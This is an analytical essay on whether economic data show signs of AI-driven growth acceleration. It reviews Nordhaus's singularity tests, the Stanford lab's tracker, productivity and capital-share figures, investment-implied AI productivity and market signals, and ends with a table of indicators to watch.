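Economic growth alone is a noisy sign of acceleration. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that computing starts with 5% of income and computing power doubles every two years. After two years, computing's share of income is 6.9% if the elasticity of substitution is 2, and 2.6% if it is 0.5. Computing's contribution to economic growth differs by only 1.5 percentage points between the two cases, which a mild recession could hide. But one share is 2.7 times the other, so economists could identify the right elasticity much sooner from the share than from growth.

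### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

Nordhaus derived six tests from his growth model. In his 2017 draft, three were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. The two positive tests imply that growth won't reach 20% a year, his threshold for the singularity, for about a century or more.

In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus keeps this conclusion but calls it tentative, and presents the tests as a source of early warning. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* gives a slightly different account of the published tests. It replaces substitutability and mismeasurement with the price of capital goods, which should fall quickly, and wages, which should accelerate, but neither was happening.

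The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the original tests up to date and adds other indicators, for a total of 12. On July 1, 2026, the lab rated two as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It found no decisive evidence overall.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates the values to expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. A current reading in the top 5% of simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. Six of the 12 indicators rate as mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. But an indicator that was already rising before 2010 can get a strong rating just by continuing to rise at its old pace. Both strong indicators did that, so their ratings are poor evidence of acceleration.

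### Substituting capital for labour

A singularity in Nordhaus's model requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. He estimated it for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2014 by comparing changes in the ratio of capital to labour with changes in their shares of income. He got 1.08 when he assumed that technology had improved both equally, and 0.66 when he allowed it to steadily favour one. Estimates in earlier studies he reviewed ranged from about 0.7 to 1.25, so he called this test ambiguous. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper, Hanson took the best estimates to be below 1.

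Information capital looked more promising over the long run. For information-processing equipment, Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of 1.57 between 1929 and 2015, but only 0.71 after 2000. The elasticity for software stayed above 1, at 1.25. He also found that, across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers had shifted their spending slightly away from the categories that were getting cheaper fastest, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

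The Stanford lab doesn't track this elasticity, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. The fall in computers' share of American business income since 2000 suggests a value just below 1 for computing, but most of the fall came before the AI boom.

### Productivity growth

The model also predicts accelerating productivity. Nordhaus tested this with estimates of American total factor productivity since 1890. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so he scored the test as negative. He noted that even a positive result would be weak evidence, since productivity can accelerate for other reasons.

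In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, and he attributed part of the rise to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published an official estimate of 2.2% in March and soon lowered it to 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Quarterly figures changed much more, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* and Quartz (2026).

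| Growth in output per hour | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 2025 as a whole | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The quarterly figures are annual rates. Part of the gap between 2.7% and 2.1% may come from the choice of dates. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, productivity rose 2.8% on the first estimate and 2.5% on the second. The 2025 figures may have changed again, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since incorporated the 2026 revision of the national accounts.

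Several years of data suggest that productivity growth has improved. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* finds generally firm growth since late 2022, with a higher eight-quarter average than before the pandemic. It is harder to show that AI caused this. CME Group puts productivity growth at 3.0% in 2024, so growth slowed in 2025 even as AI use spread. The Productivity Institute warned that the strong third quarter of 2025 was only one quarter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no break in labour productivity or total factor productivity, and rates both as neutral. The economist Philip Trammell wrote in an earlier version of the lab's tracker that macroeconomic data showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

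Building data centres also raises output, whether or not anyone finds AI useful. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. That contribution, about 0.4 percentage points, came from spending on AI rather than from its use. A productivity gain from using AI should show up in the industries that use it and last after construction slows.

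### Capital's share of income

As machines replace workers in the model, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Nordhaus examined the share of American income not paid to workers between 1948 and 2015. It had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000. He counted this as a positive test result but treated the rise as an upper bound, because some analysts attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors. "Capital income" in these data also includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work.

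Capital's share of income is now one of the Stanford lab's two strong indicators. The lab describes the share as continuing its historical upward trend, which fits Nordhaus's positive result but isn't a sign of anything new. The share can also rise without automation, for example when companies face less competition.

A narrower measure gives less support to forecasts of an industrial explosion. The lab traces a dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain to find the share that goes to the owners of capital. This share would be 100% if machines could build more machines with no human help, but it has been flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

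### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected quality-adjusted capital to rise faster and faster relative to output. In his model, their ratio is proportional to

(capital's share of income)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 5. For capital's share to double from 40% to 80%, effective capital would therefore have to rise 2⁵-fold, or 32-fold, relative to output. The American data since 1960 showed nothing of the kind. The ratio of all private capital to business output had fallen slowly, and although information capital had risen relative to output, it was too small to change the total. Nordhaus scored the test as negative.

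The Stanford lab dropped this test because it isn't clear which way the ratio of capital to output should move. Companies may install a lot of equipment before output rises much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would push it down. Nordhaus's equations support this objection. Once capital's share is close to 100%, effective capital stops rising relative to output, and the measured ratio falls if statisticians don't adjust for better machines. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, though the model predicts a rise at today's capital share.

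### Information capital

If computers are taking over production, information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus measured its share of the value of American private assets and found it rising, mostly because of software and research, although the share of computers and other information-processing equipment had recently fallen. He scored the test as positive, but at the growth rate of 1960 to 2012, information capital's share would not reach 80% within a century.

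The Stanford lab gives its other strong rating to software and research as a share of business assets, which has also kept to its old upward trend. It rates two related measures as mild: software has grown relative to research since the pandemic, and information-processing equipment has recovered as a share of business equipment. The recovery is a real change of direction, but the AI boom has so far only returned that share to its level in the early 2000s, when economic growth did not accelerate.

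### Growth that the statistics miss

Nordhaus tested whether productivity is already accelerating without official figures recording it. He argued that such errors would affect the figures for other industries. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, they will also underestimate the airline's inputs, and its total factor productivity will seem to rise unusually fast. In industry data from 1987 to 2014, computer and electronics makers stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year, but he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

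This check can't detect errors in the figures for goods that consumers buy directly, such as phones. Nordhaus estimated that these purchases were about 2.5% of GDP and supposed that official figures understated their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He gave the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25, ten times as much. An error of 0.25 points would be noticeable when total factor productivity grows by 1% a year, but it would be far too small to hide a singularity.

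The Stanford lab does not track this test yet, because nobody regularly publishes estimates of unrecorded growth. It plans to use GDP-B, its own alternative measure of GDP. Free AI services could leave more growth unrecorded, since a chatbot that answers a medical question at no charge adds nothing to measured consumption.

### From trends to dates

Nordhaus turned the two positive tests into dates by extending their trends. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. The share was roughly 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it needed another 85 years:

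(80 − 40) / 0.47 ≈ 85

This gives a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period used to measure the trend. A summary table in the draft gives 100 years instead, which would be closer to 2117. At the slower pace since 1990, 0.2 points a year, it would take 200 years.

A straight-line projection misses any acceleration that comes late. If lilies cover 1% of a pond and double every year, they will fill it in less than seven years, but a straight line based on their spread from 0.5% to 1% over the past year would predict almost 200. Nordhaus's estimate has the same problem. If the annual rise in capital's share doubled every 20 years, the share would reach 80% in about 40 years, and if it doubled every ten years, in 28.

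There was no such doubling in the data he used, and the Stanford lab reports none since. The dates a century or more away are best read as projections that assume nothing changes, so they don't rule out an earlier singularity. A commenter on the forum post accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that they rest on a little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. Hanson did not raise the problem of late acceleration. He thought the evidence had contradicted four of the model's six predictions, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

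A more serious difficulty is that AI might improve greatly inside a few laboratories before other businesses use it. None of the six tests would give much warning of that. They can show whether computing is changing the economy, but predicting what AI will soon be able to do requires testing the AI itself.

### What technology firms' spending implies

Investment may give earlier warning, because companies spend money before they earn the return. Wachter and Wachter use the spending of five large American technology firms to work out how much more productive those firms expect AI to be.

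They start from 2022, when the five firms invested $155 billion. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investment only replaced what wore out, the firms owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, actual and expected spending adds up to $2,452 billion. The method assumes that a firm wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so a firm that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. The productivity multiple that justifies the spending is then

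(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

In this calculation, the firms first increase their capital to 2.7 times its old level, then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years.

The 2.7-fold gain applies only to the AI sector, which began as about 3% of the economy. That gain alone raises American GDP by about 5% by 2030. To get larger numbers, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

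| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average of the three outcomes is about 26%. But only the first row follows from the investment data, because the other two depend on the 50% chances that Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Their "singularity" would not meet the thresholds used by Nordhaus or Davidson, since an extra 58% over seven years is 6.8% a year, or perhaps 9% with ordinary growth added.

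The 2.7-fold estimate is fairly robust to its main assumptions. It would fall to 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, and to 2.3 if equipment lasted six years instead of four. Whether the firms are right is less certain. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Each firm may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The calculation therefore measures the firms' expectations and is weaker evidence about AI's actual effect.

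### What markets and forecasters expect

Interest rates reflect the expectations of far more people, because savers who expect to be much richer demand a higher return. The Stanford lab tracks the ten-year interest rate on American government bonds after inflation. During 2026, it changed its rating of this measure from neutral to mild evidence of acceleration. Wachter and Wachter put the 30-year rate at 2.7%.

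In Hanson's savings equation, with risk aversion at 1, the ten-year interest rate would rise by about 32 percentage points if investors were certain that the economy would double every two years for the next decade. Today's rates show that investors aren't certain of this. But a 50% chance would raise the rate by only 6.5 points and a 10% chance by one point, because the bond keeps its value if the boom doesn't happen. Government borrowing could easily cause a one-point rise too. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence that they think it impossible.

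Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Even if AI comes to dominate the economy, safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three. They add that faster growth would make government debt easier to repay, which could hold bond yields down.

Share prices imply that investors are more optimistic. In May 2026, dividends on large American companies were 1.06% of share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. They get this growth by assuming a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another jump in AI productivity. If investors required a return of 7% instead, dividends would need to grow by only 6%. The estimate also leaves out share buybacks. If companies returned as much cash through buybacks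 as through dividends, total payouts would need to grow by only about 6% to give investors an 8% return. Profits can also outgrow the economy for years, so none of these rates is a forecast of GDP growth.

Individual forecasts differ far more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, too little to show up in annual data. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. That means growth of 12% to 15% a year, which is still below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

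Forecasts of AI's abilities are bolder than most forecasts of growth. Wachter and Wachter cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Even if those dates are right, growth could still be slow for years afterwards if businesses take a long time to put the machines to work.

### Indicators to watch

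Each threshold below is a rough judgement, set high enough that an ordinary data revision or one good year should not push an indicator past it. Several indicators moving together would be much better evidence of acceleration than one, especially if productivity rose in industries that use AI and not only in those that build it.

| Indicator (United States unless stated) | Latest reading | Direction | Would count for acceleration | Would count against |
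|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | 3.1% forecast for 2026 | Roughly flat | Above 5% for three years, without a preceding slump | Stays near 3% |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% in 2025, 3.6% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Above its pre-pandemic pace, no clear break | Averages over 4% for three years | Returns to its pre-pandemic pace |
| Total factor productivity | Near recent levels | Flat | Speeds up across industries that use AI | Speeds up only among makers of computers |
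| Elasticity between capital and labour | Around 1 | Unclear | New estimates well above 1 by several methods | New estimates well below 1 |
| Capital's share of income | Above its 2010 level | Rising on its old trend | Rises by more than 1 point a year | Stalls or falls while AI use spreads |
| Capital's share of electronics spending, through the supply chain | No sign of self-copying production | Flat or slightly down | Rises steadily towards 100% | Stays flat as chip output multiplies |
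| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to early-2000s levels | Rising | Passes its old peak and keeps rising | Falls as computing gets cheaper |
| Real interest rates | 2.7% on 30-year bonds | Up slightly | Rise by 3 points or more with no surge in public borrowing | Fall while AI investment stays high |
| AI productivity implied by investment | 2.7-fold gain | Rising | Revenue grows enough to repay the spending | Firms cut spending and write off equipment |
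| Electricity generation | Growth slightly above its historical average | Up slightly | Grows by more than 5% a year for several years | Returns to its old growth rate |
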